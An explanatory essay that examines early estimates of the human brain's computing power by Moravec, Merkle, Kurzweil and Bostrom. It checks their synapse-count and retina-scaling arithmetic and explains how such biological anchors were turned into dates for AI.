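# Early estimates of the brain's computing power: what they got wrong, and what that means for biological anchors today

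## How a figure for the brain becomes a date for AI

For about fifty years, people have used the human brain to guess when machines will match human abilities. They estimate how much computing the brain does, then use the rate at which computers are improving to work out when computers will do as much.

Much of this work goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he wrote that the computers used in his field were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at tasks such as seeing, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. He revised both the figure and the date several times, including in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The computer scientist Ralph Merkle took up the question in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the inventor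 Ray Kurzweil in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Their figures for the brain ran from 10^12 (a trillion) to 10^17 operations per second, and most of their dates fell between 2004 and 2030.

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. In 2020 it published a far longer attempt at the same estimate, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Forecasters now call such an estimate a biological anchor, meaning a number from biology that helps them guess how much computing human-level AI needs.

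### Neurons, spikes and operations

The brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that receive signals through their branches and send their own along an output fibre. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the fibre. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

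The fibre divides at its far end, and each ending meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a narrow gap. An arriving spike can make the ending release molecules into the gap. These bind to the receiving neuron and push its voltage up or down, making it more or less likely to spike. The size of the push differs between synapses and changes with their past activity. One spike arriving at one synapse is a synaptic event. Early estimates of the number of synapses in the brain ranged from 10^14 to 10^15, so even a modest firing rate would produce an enormous number of events.

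Converting synaptic events into computing power requires a unit. Early estimates counted operations, or basic steps of computation, but each author chose a different step. Bostrom counted the bits that reach synapses, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. Kurzweil counted calculations at the connections between neurons. Moravec counted the instructions that a robot-vision program executes, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Merkle used three different steps in one short article: synapse operations, additions, and the one-millimetre jumps by which a spike travels along an insulated fibre. He thought additions were more powerful steps, so he was not surprised that the brain performed fewer of them. Two estimates of 10^14 operations may therefore refer to quite different amounts of computation.

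Later authors mostly count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. For scale, Carlsmith put a $10,000 graphics chip of 2020 at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

An AI system's running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate it once it is finished, and its training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Training means running the system on a great many examples and adjusting its internal settings along the way, so it takes far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train. A computer just fast enough to classify one picture per second would need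 more than thirty years to train the network.

### The argument in three steps

The classic way to forecast a date for AI is to estimate the brain's operations per second, extend the trend in computer speed, and find the year in which the trend line crosses the brain figure.

For the estimate, the early authors had three methods:

- **Count the parts.** Multiply the number of neurons by the synapses on each and by the signals per second.
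- **Scale up a part.** Take a piece of the nervous system whose job engineers can already program, such as the retina at the back of the eye, find out how much computing the program needs, and multiply by how much larger the whole brain is.
- **Divide the energy.** Divide the brain's power supply by the energy that one operation costs, which gives a ceiling.

The rest is arithmetic. If the brain performs B operations per second, today's computer performs C, and computers double in speed every T years, then

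years until the crossing = T × log2(B / C)

where log2(B / C) is the number of doublings that separate the computer from the brain.

A hypothetical forecaster in 1990 credits the brain with 10^15 operations per second, knows of a machine that does 10^12, and expects machine speed to double every 18 months. Closing that thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, so the forecaster's date for AI is 2005. If the true figure for the brain is 10^17, the gap is a factor of 100,000, which takes between 16 and 17 doublings, and the date moves to 2015. A hundredfold error in the brain figure therefore changes the date by only ten years.

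The early authors knew that even large errors in their inputs would move the predicted date only a little, so they were relaxed about those inputs. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that changing his brain figure by orders of magnitude would shift the prediction by relatively few years. Bostrom estimated that a tenfold increase would add three to five years.

The trend line deserves at least as much suspicion. In 1992 Kurzweil started from a specialised Ricoh neural computer that processed 128 million connections per second, compared with 2 × 10^16 for the brain. He assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, quadrupling total power, and calculated that hardware would match the brain in 2012. If total power only doubles every 18 months, as is usually assumed, the same calculation gives about 2033.

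A forecaster also has to say which computer the line describes. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's brain figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he focused on when the hardware would cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s. Bostrom based his forecast on the world's fastest supercomputer and allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get a comparable one. The computer also needs enough memory, and in Kurzweil's 1992 forecast, personal machines reach the brain's memory capacity seven years after they reach its speed.

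### The brain figure, the hardware date and the AI date

A forecast of this kind contains three separate estimates. The brain figure is the number of operations per second that would be enough to do what the brain does. The hardware date is the year in which the computer industry will reach that speed at a certain price. The AI date is the year in which a machine will match people.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. Chips could stop improving before they reach the brain figure, even if that figure is correct. AI could also arrive early, on hardware slower than the brain figure, without proving the figure wrong. Carlsmith says explicitly that his numbers describe how much computing power would be enough, given the right software, and not the minimum needed, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

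Bostrom's paper is a real case in which the hardware date held but the AI date did not. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and he expected such machines to reach his lower figure for the brain, 10^14, between 2004 and 2008. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, on schedule. He also reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in March 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains) by 2033 at less than half. It is hard to tell from the evidence of 2005 whether 10^14 was too low for the brain, or whether it was enough and nobody knew what program to run.

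None of these authors thought that hardware alone would be enough for AI. Merkle called the software "a major challenge" and gave no date for AI. Kurzweil gave the same warning in both essays, and he hoped to get the software by scanning brains and copying their design. Bostrom made a separate forecast, which he called "a wild guess", that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules and initial wiring well enough to imitate them. His date for AI therefore depended on whichever came later, the hardware or the neuroscience, and only the hardware forecast was based on a measured trend.

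Moravec tied AI progress to hardware more closely. His evidence was that programs had improved in step with the machines that ran them. With 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, with 10 it could follow complex patches of grey, and with 100 it could follow a road. He argued that AI had stagnated for decades because researchers had been stuck at 1 MIPS.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought those fields depended on processor speed. They had chosen fields where they believed the limit was how much a program knew, so faster chips were no particular reason to expect progress there. The objection is sound, because examples from fields limited by speed cannot show that speed limits the others.

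Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the day. In his toy model, a thousand researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 10^8 MIPS. They succeed in year 20, when their computers reach that speed. If half of them lose their jobs and the rest get machines twice as fast, they succeed in year 19, provided that 500 people can make the same discoveries in that time. The hardware date and the AI date coincide in this model because Moravec assumed that they would. Hanson replied that completing the model would require knowing how many rounds of trial and error the job takes, what each costs, and how the number of rounds depends on the number of researchers.

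Machine learning makes it possible to partly quantify the software objection. A computer that reaches the brain figure has, at best, enough compute to run a system as capable as a person. If the system has to learn its abilities, it must first be trained, which takes compute of its own. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. But his date was for the computer inside the robot. Carlsmith points out that training turns compute and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so an estimate of training compute is a partial measure of how hard the software is to produce. It doesn't show what data the system needs or which abilities a given kind of training will produce.

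The hardware date and the AI date are easy to confuse, even for the forecasters. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) set out to describe how his expectations for the arrival of human-level robotic intelligence had changed over thirty years, but nearly every date he gave was for computing power.

The dates in the table below are likewise hardware dates. The two 1996 estimates, one by Robert Freitas and one by Malickas, come from a longer list compiled in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Published estimates from all periods span a much wider range, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The highest comes from an author who treated protein structures inside neurons as the units of computing.

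| Author | Year | Method | Figure (per second) | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1974 | Count switching operations | 10^12 operations | About 1984, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Moravec | 1988 | Scale up the retina by number of neurons | 10^13 operations | Affordable computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Merkle | 1989 | All three methods | 10^13 to 10^16 operations | "Soon" |
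| Kurzweil | 1992 | Count connections | 2 × 10^16 calculations | Personal neural computer by 2012 |
| Freitas | 1996 | Count synapses | 10^14 bits | None listed |
| Malickas | 1996 | Count synapses | 10^15 to 10^18 synaptic operations | None listed |
| Moravec | 1998 | Scale up the retina by volume | 10^14 instructions | Supercomputer by about 2008, $1,000 machine in the 2020s |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Moravec's retina figure (low), count of synapses (high) | 10^14 to 10^17 operations | Supercomputer in 2004–2008 (low) or 2015–2024 (high) |
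| Kurzweil | 2001 | Count connections | 2 × 10^16 calculations | Supercomputer by 2010, $1,000 machine by about 2023 |

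## Counting synapses and spikes: the 1998 figure of 10^17

Bostrom worked out his upper figure for the brain in four short sentences. He multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the signals that cross each synapse per second, and the bits in each signal:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

Bostrom rounded this down to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving later called this general approach the "mechanistic method", which means estimating how much computing it takes to model the brain's parts in enough detail to match its performance. Bostrom's version is about as simple as the method gets, which makes it easy to check.

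### Where the four inputs came from

Bostrom cited no source for any of the four numbers. All four already appear in version 1.1 of the paper (Bostrom 1997), dated 10 December 1997. He left them unchanged in the 1998 revision and did not correct them in his later postscripts.

The first two figures are unremarkable. Merkle had found a range of 10^10 to 10^12 neurons in a neuroscience textbook, and 10^11 is in the middle of that range. At 5,000 synapses per neuron, the whole brain would have 5 × 10^14 synapses, which is within the range of 10^13 to 10^15 that *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, an article on Merkle's website, gives for estimates of the time.

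Bostrom's average firing rate of 100 Hz is harder to defend. Some nerves do spike that fast. In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann gave 50 to 200 pulses per second as the usual range in fibres that signal the strength of a light or a pressure. But those fibres are responding to a stimulus, and an average over the brain has to include all the nearly silent neurons. Merkle had already used a rate ten times lower, 10 Hz, in 1989, citing a standard textbook, Kandel and Schwartz's *Principles of Neural Science*. Later measurements suggest an average of roughly 1 Hz or less.

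Bostrom presented the last input as a placeholder, writing "say, 5 bits" for each spike. Five bits can distinguish 32 possibilities, but a spike is an all-or-nothing pulse, and he did not say what the possibilities would be.

### From bits to operations

Multiplying the four inputs gives bits per second, but Bostrom stated the answer in operations per second. He therefore assumed one operation per bit, without saying so.

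The right number could be lower. Computers process many bits in a single operation, typically 64 in a supercomputer, so a 5-bit signal need not take more operations than a 1-bit signal. Dropping the factor of 5 for that reason leaves 5 × 10^16. The right number could also be much higher, because the receiving neuron combines each spike with thousands of other inputs, and reproducing how it does so might take a computer many steps.

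Another problem with reading the product as information is that a neuron sends the same spike to all of its output synapses, and 5,000 copies of a message contain no more information than one. Multiplying by the number of synapses makes sense only if the forecaster is counting computation and each synapse performs its own operations on the spike. The most charitable reading of Bostrom's calculation is therefore 5 × 10^16 synaptic events per second, with five operations allowed for each.

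The research group AI Impacts has tried to make the conversion explicit. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication in the brain separately from computation, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. In the brain, the links are connections between neurons, and the group estimates between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Across eight supercomputers, it found a fairly steady ratio of computation to communication, roughly 500 FLOP for each link followed. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

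Bostrom's figure falls inside that range, but he assumed at least 80 times as many signals and about a hundredth as much computing per signal. These differences largely cancel, so the similar totals are no reason to trust his inputs. The AI Impacts conversion is weak too, since the group has not investigated whether a ratio found in supercomputers holds for brains.

### An upper bound, with conditions

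Bostrom called 10^17 an upper bound and wrote that the true value "might be much lower". When he quoted the count again in 2003, he gave it as 10^16 to 10^17.

His main reason was redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the background noise, so many spikes may do the work of one. The 10^17 figure assumes no redundancy, and he took this to explain why it is a thousand times Moravec's estimate of 10^14, which came from the retina. He saw no reason to think the retina is more redundant than the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If anything, he expected the cortex to be more redundant, because evolution has probably optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than abstract thought.

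But any errors in the inputs also contribute to the gap. If the average firing rate is 1 Hz, the count falls a hundredfold without any appeal to redundancy, leaving only a factor of ten to explain. Bostrom's caveat was correct in direction, but he attributed the excess to the way the brain is built when much of it came from the firing rate he assumed.

Moravec's lower estimate allows about 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, whereas 10^17 allows a million. To work within the lower estimate, programmers would have to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with modules that do the same job with less computation. Bostrom thought that anyone who understood the brain well enough to simulate it neuron by neuron could probably do this. But he added that if they had to build a whole brain before they could design the modules, the reduction would come too late to help with the first human-level AI.

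Bostrom's claim that the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 holds only if simple, standardised units are enough for intelligence. He thought this was "a good bet", though he acknowledged that there is no limit to the computing a neuroscientist can use to simulate one cell. His upper bound did not cover copying a brain in detail, for which he and Sandberg gave figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s in 2008, depending on how much of the biology the copy included. Even the lowest is ten times his earlier ceiling, though matching a brain's abilities is easier than copying its workings.

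Whether a neuron fires can depend on exactly when its inputs arrive, and Bostrom conceded in a separate note that this was a more serious objection than most. He thought a simulation with one-millisecond steps could handle spike timing in all but a few special cases, such as locating a sound by comparing input from the two ears. His figure assumed ten-millisecond steps, so using the shorter steps would raise it tenfold. He left it unchanged because he believed his other inputs were already too high.

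In the main text, 100 Hz is how often neurons fire, but in the note it is how often the simulation updates. A program that recalculates every synapse at every update does the same amount of work however often neurons fire, so using a lower firing rate would not change the estimate. It would lower the estimate proportionally if the program calculated only when a spike arrived. Someone could therefore reject 100 Hz as a firing rate and still defend it as a time step, but that defense would depend on one way of writing the software, and the brain's activity would no longer support the figure.

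The rate also affects Bostrom's conclusion about memory. Computers had historically offered about one byte of memory for each operation per second. If each synapse handles 100 signals per second, a machine fast enough to simulate it would have at least 100 bytes to store its state. Bostrom guessed that a synapse needs about one byte, so he expected speed to be the bottleneck and based his forecast on speed alone. At one signal per second, most of that margin disappears, and memory becomes about as much of a constraint as speed.

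### Merkle, Kurzweil and von Neumann

Merkle and Kurzweil had both multiplied the number of synapses by a signaling rate before Bostrom. Merkle took 10^15 synapses at 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 synapse operations per second. He counted each event as one operation and never mentioned bits, so he avoided Bostrom's change of units.

Kurzweil got his figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He published it with the same inputs in November 1992, though it is familiar from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was still using it in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he expected $1,000 worth of computing to match it in about twenty years.

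In 1992 he did not explain the 200. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil justified it by saying that a connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, so it can act at most 200 times per second. He multiplied by this maximum rate as if every connection in the brain worked at it all the time.

The 2005 book uses the synapse count for a different purpose, to estimate the computing power needed to copy a particular person's mind. Kurzweil rounded the count to 10^16 events per second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each, to capture the complicated ways in which a neuron's branches combine their inputs. The result was 10^19 calculations per second, which he treated as an upper bound. For the easier task of building a machine that does what a brain does, he now preferred estimates scaled up from regions that engineers had already imitated, including parts of the visual and hearing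 systems. These gave 10^14 to 10^15, and he raised the figure to 10^16 to be conservative. The book therefore uses 10^16 for both operations and events within a few paragraphs. By 2024, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he had lowered his figure for the brain to 10^14.

| Count | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
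| Kurzweil, 1992 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17, rounded to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (copying a person) | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^19, rounded to 10^19 |

These counts differ by a factor of 10 in the number of synapses, 20 in the signalling rate, and 1,000 in the operations per signal. The largest disagreement is about how much computing a forecaster thinks one synaptic event represents, which is the input least related to biology.

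The table also shows that agreement between totals means little. Merkle's and Kurzweil's first estimates differ by only a factor of two, but Merkle assumes ten times as many synapses, each working at a twentieth of the rate. Combining Merkle's synapse count with Kurzweil's rate would give 2 × 10^17, while the opposite combination would give 10^15. Bostrom's unrounded total is 25 times Merkle's because he assumes half as many synapses, ten times the rate and five times the operations per signal.

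Von Neumann's count came decades earlier and concerned memory. He assumed 10^10 nerve cells, treated each one as if it were a sense receptor, and credited it with 14 distinct impressions per second, which he reckoned as 14 bits. A life of 60 years lasts about 2 × 10^9 seconds. If the brain never truly erases anything, it must be able to hold

14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

Von Neumann's estimate counts bits received, and he based his figure of 14 on how many impressions a receptor can tell apart, not on how often it spikes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* mistakenly describes the estimate as a count of all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, and considers it almost certainly too large.

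As a rate, von Neumann's figure is 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second, nearly two million times lower than Bostrom's. Bostrom assumed 10 times as many neurons and about 36 times as many bits per second for each unit. The remaining factor of 5,000 arises because von Neumann counted a message once, at the cell that received it, while Bostrom counted it at every synapse. Von Neumann wrote that the synapse is the better unit if a neuron responds to particular combinations of inputs, and he thought counting synapses might raise the number of basic elements by a factor of 10 to 100.

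### The dates Bostrom drew from it

Bostrom used Moore's law to estimate when supercomputers would reach 10^17, assuming that computer chips double in power every 12 or 18 months. The shorter doubling time gave a date of about 2015, and the longer one gave 2024. These dates match the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, which is a little over 17 doublings from the 1.5 × 10^12 of December 1997. The rounded figure would have given the end of 2013 and the end of 2021. He suggested moving the dates slightly earlier because programmers would surely find some ways to reduce the computation needed.

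This did well as a hardware forecast. The supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, inside his window. But he had little reason to expect this success, because he had also written that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. That meant he could not rely on the trend after 2012, and both of his dates for the upper figure are later than that.

Bostrom based his guess that neuroscience would know enough by about 2012 on the field's recent growth. Computational neuroscience had barely existed fifteen years earlier, in 1982, and he thought another fifteen years with better instruments might be enough. He also argued that the task was smaller than it looked, because one part of a young animal's cortex can take over the work of another. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to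 visual features. Bostrom inferred that the cortex is largely general-purpose and that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, which researchers would only have to identify and copy.

He looked to the brain for these rules partly because he doubted the main alternative, backpropagation, which is the standard method for training artificial neural networks. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but, he wrote, "doesn't scale well". Engineers have since used it to train networks with many billions of connections. His software forecast, already uncertain about the date, was therefore also wrong about the method.

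Bostrom tracked hardware progress in his postscripts. In August 2000 he thought it was ahead of schedule, because IBM was planning Blue Gene, a machine that would exceed 10^15 operations per second by around 2005. In October 2005, Blue Gene/L reached about a quarter of that speed.

In the final postscript, of March 2008, he explained how his odds of less than 50 percent for superintelligence by 2033 were consistent with the paper's abstract, where he had promised to outline "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of the century. He said he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had never denied that someone could make a case against.

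## Scaling up the retina: Moravec's estimates

Bostrom's lower figure for the brain, 10^14 operations per second, came from Moravec, who scaled it up from an estimate for the retina. Moravec built vision systems for robots, so he knew how much computing a job like the retina's took. Researchers also understood the retina unusually well, because it lies at the edge of the nervous system, where they could study it even in living animals, and because its job is simple compared with what happens deeper in the brain.

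### The calculation

A human retina contains about 100 million neurons, which Moravec sorted into five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass their signals through horizontal, bipolar and amacrine cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose output fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers a small patch of the image and signals how the brightness there differs from the surrounding area or changes over time. Moravec therefore treated the retina's output as a million edge and motion detections.

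A robot can find an edge in a similar way, by comparing the brightness of one spot in a video image with the average around it. Moravec reckoned that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. He assumed ten complete images per second, roughly the rate above which people cannot tell separate frames apart. The retina's work then comes to

10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

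The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times that of the retina:

10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

In a later version, Moravec compared the retina and the brain by weight. He put the retina at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain about 75,000 times as heavy, and rounded the ratio up to 100,000.

The inputs are rough. People can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, although Moravec argued in 1976 that special detectors handle the faster rates. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) raises the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred", yet its total for the brain stays just under 10^14. Moravec described the step from retina to brain as "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

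The 1976 essay had applied the same idea to the visual system alone. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and that it is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on the image. At ten images per second, human vision would perform 10,000 of these whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to 100,000 because a flexible computer would not need to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

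In 1998 Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, the same match would imply an efficiency of one three-hundredth, which is about as plausible.

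### Neurons, volume or something else

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec used the same figure for the retina but got only 10^13 for the brain. Moravec says he scaled up by neuron count in 1988 and switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

That account doesn't quite fit the numbers. With 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, scaling by neuron count gives a ratio of 1,000 and a total of 10^12. To get 10^13, Moravec needed a ratio of 10,000, which is midway, in orders of magnitude, between the ratios for neurons and volume. He had already noted in his 1988 book that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so he probably chose 10,000 as a compromise.

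Anders Sandberg, who later wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* with Bostrom, objected to the use of volume in the same 1998 exchange as Hanson. He thought differences in tissue structure made volumes impossible to compare, and preferred to count neurons. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, or 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. But his ratios are smaller than Moravec's 100,000, so they would lower the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100.

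Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same energy and materials. He therefore expected brains to do as much computing as possible per unit of volume, however many cells that took. Later research on the retina gives him some support. Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology reports evidence that some types of retinal cell became smaller and more numerous as the visual cortex grew. If evolution can change the size and number of cells this freely, neuron count is a poor guide to how much computing the neurons do.

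Scaling by volume is also uncertain because authors disagree about the retina's size. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams in 2010, twenty times Moravec's figure. With Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12 instructions per second.

Merkle's 1989 estimate shows how much the result depends on the assumed ratio of brain to retina. He assumed that a ganglion cell's output takes about 100 additions to compute and that the retina computes it 100 times per second, ten times Moravec's rate. A million cells therefore perform 10^10 additions per second. He put the brain at 10^10 to 10^12 neurons, or 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second for the brain. This hundredfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of neurons. Merkle found the result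 "in good agreement" with Moravec's, but this was partly because he combined a higher figure for the retina with a lower ratio. With Moravec's later ratio of 100,000, he would have got 10^15.

The table below applies several possible ratios, as compiled by Carlsmith, to both figures for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Total from Moravec's 10^9 instructions | Total from Merkle's 10^10 additions |
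|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^15 to 10^16 |

Even the neuron count depends on what a forecaster includes. Most of the retina's 100 million cells are light sensors, but in bright light vision relies mostly on the cones, which number about five million. Leaving out the other light sensors would make the brain several times larger relative to the retina.

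### What else the retina does

In 1998, a commenter named Paul Hughes argued that Moravec had ignored structures inside neurons that might also compute. Moravec answered that he had compared a program with the whole retina rather than starting from neurons, so his figure covered every mechanism that contributed to the result, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

Moravec's method has a real advantage over counting synapses, because a forecaster who knows what a circuit produces can ignore how it works. But the advantage depends on having a complete list of what the circuit produces, and Moravec's list was too short. Neuroscientists have since catalogued many other computations in the retina. It can compensate for the delay in its own signals by anticipating where a moving object will be. It can also signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, adjust to enormous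 changes in lighting, and help suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

The five kinds of neuron have also turned out to be broad classes. Biologists now distinguish about 70 types of cell in the human retina, including around 20 types of ganglion cell. This suggests that the million fibres carry more than two sorts of message, though more types do not necessarily mean more computation.

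Researchers have also tried to reproduce the retina's output directly by training artificial neural networks to predict when ganglion cells will spike. Carlsmith estimated how much computing two of these models need.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on recordings of salamander retinas responding to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the retina's variability. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but most of that computation can be shared among many cells. With 2,500 cells sharing it, the network needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells.

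Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate retinal cells with a network that feeds its earlier results back in as inputs. The network captured about 80 percent of the variation that a model could explain. At roughly 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, modeling the whole retina this way would take 10^14 FLOP/s.

Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell, so these models require 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation. Scaling them up by the ratios in the table would give between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The top of that range is a million times Moravec's estimate.

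Some of the difference could come from the computations Moravec left out, but it would be surprising if they multiplied the work by 10,000. A more likely reason is that the networks predict the spikes of particular cells, while Moravec's programs only had to find the edges and movements that the spikes signal. He said his figure was probably too low for simulating neurons, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. The networks are probably also larger than necessary, because the computation they require depends on design choices and researchers have done little to find the smallest network that works.

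EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten colour pictures per second, each with many more pixels than the small black-and-white images given to the retina models. That is ten times Moravec's figure for the retina and a thousandth of what the less demanding retina model needs. The network has to detect edges, and it also identifies the object, which the retina doesn't do.

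But none of these systems fully replaces a retina. The retina models cover a narrow range of scenes and don't adapt to changes in lighting. A complete model might need more computing power than either. Carlsmith treated the models as weak evidence for a higher brain figure, which seems right as long as nobody knows how much of the spike pattern the rest of the brain uses.

### Whether the retina is typical

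Moravec also assumed that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Sandberg doubted this. The retina is highly optimised and has a regular layout, and it has to be a flat sheet to do its job. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which might fit far more computing into the same space. Sandberg's own rough estimate, based on links between groups of cortical neurons, was 10^16 events per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But it used the same rate of 100 spikes per second that makes Bostrom's count too high.

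Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical of brain tissue, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. But he didn't know whether using the retina made his estimate too high or too low. Vision matters so much to survival, and a transparent retina has so little room, that evolution may have packed computing more densely into it than into average brain tissue, which would make his estimate too high. On the other hand, evolution had more designs to choose from in tissue that doesn't have to be transparent, and if it found better ones, his estimate was too low.

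Later findings haven't settled whether the retina is a good basis for estimating the whole brain's computing power. The retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, so a program that copies it can mostly leave out learning. Its signals also run mainly in one direction, whereas the cortex has more connections and more loops. Both differences suggest that the brain needs more computing for its size than the retina does. Animals with small brains often do complicated processing in the eye. Frogs, for example, have cells there that respond to small, dark, moving objects such as flies. Primates leave more of this work to the cortex, and humans have only about half as many types of retinal cell as mice. The human retina may therefore be one of the simpler ones, which is another reason that scaling up from it could give too low an estimate for the brain.

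Several retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless fairly sympathetic to the method. One of them, Markus Meister, did not think the retina was particularly simple compared with other neural circuits.

### What Moravec predicted

Moravec's forecasts have become a standard example of how this kind of reasoning fails, partly because of a date he didn't give. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised forecasts based on biology through a series of imaginary conversations. In a scene set in 1988, a character called Moravec presents *Mind Children* and announces that strong AI will arrive in about 2010.

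Readers objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that in his 1998 paper, Moravec had only said when cheap hardware would be available. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his argument in the ten years after the book. The AI researcher Paul Christiano then quoted the book, in which Moravec predicted that if progress continued, the "10 teraops required for a humanlike computer" (10^13 operations per second) would be available for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030.

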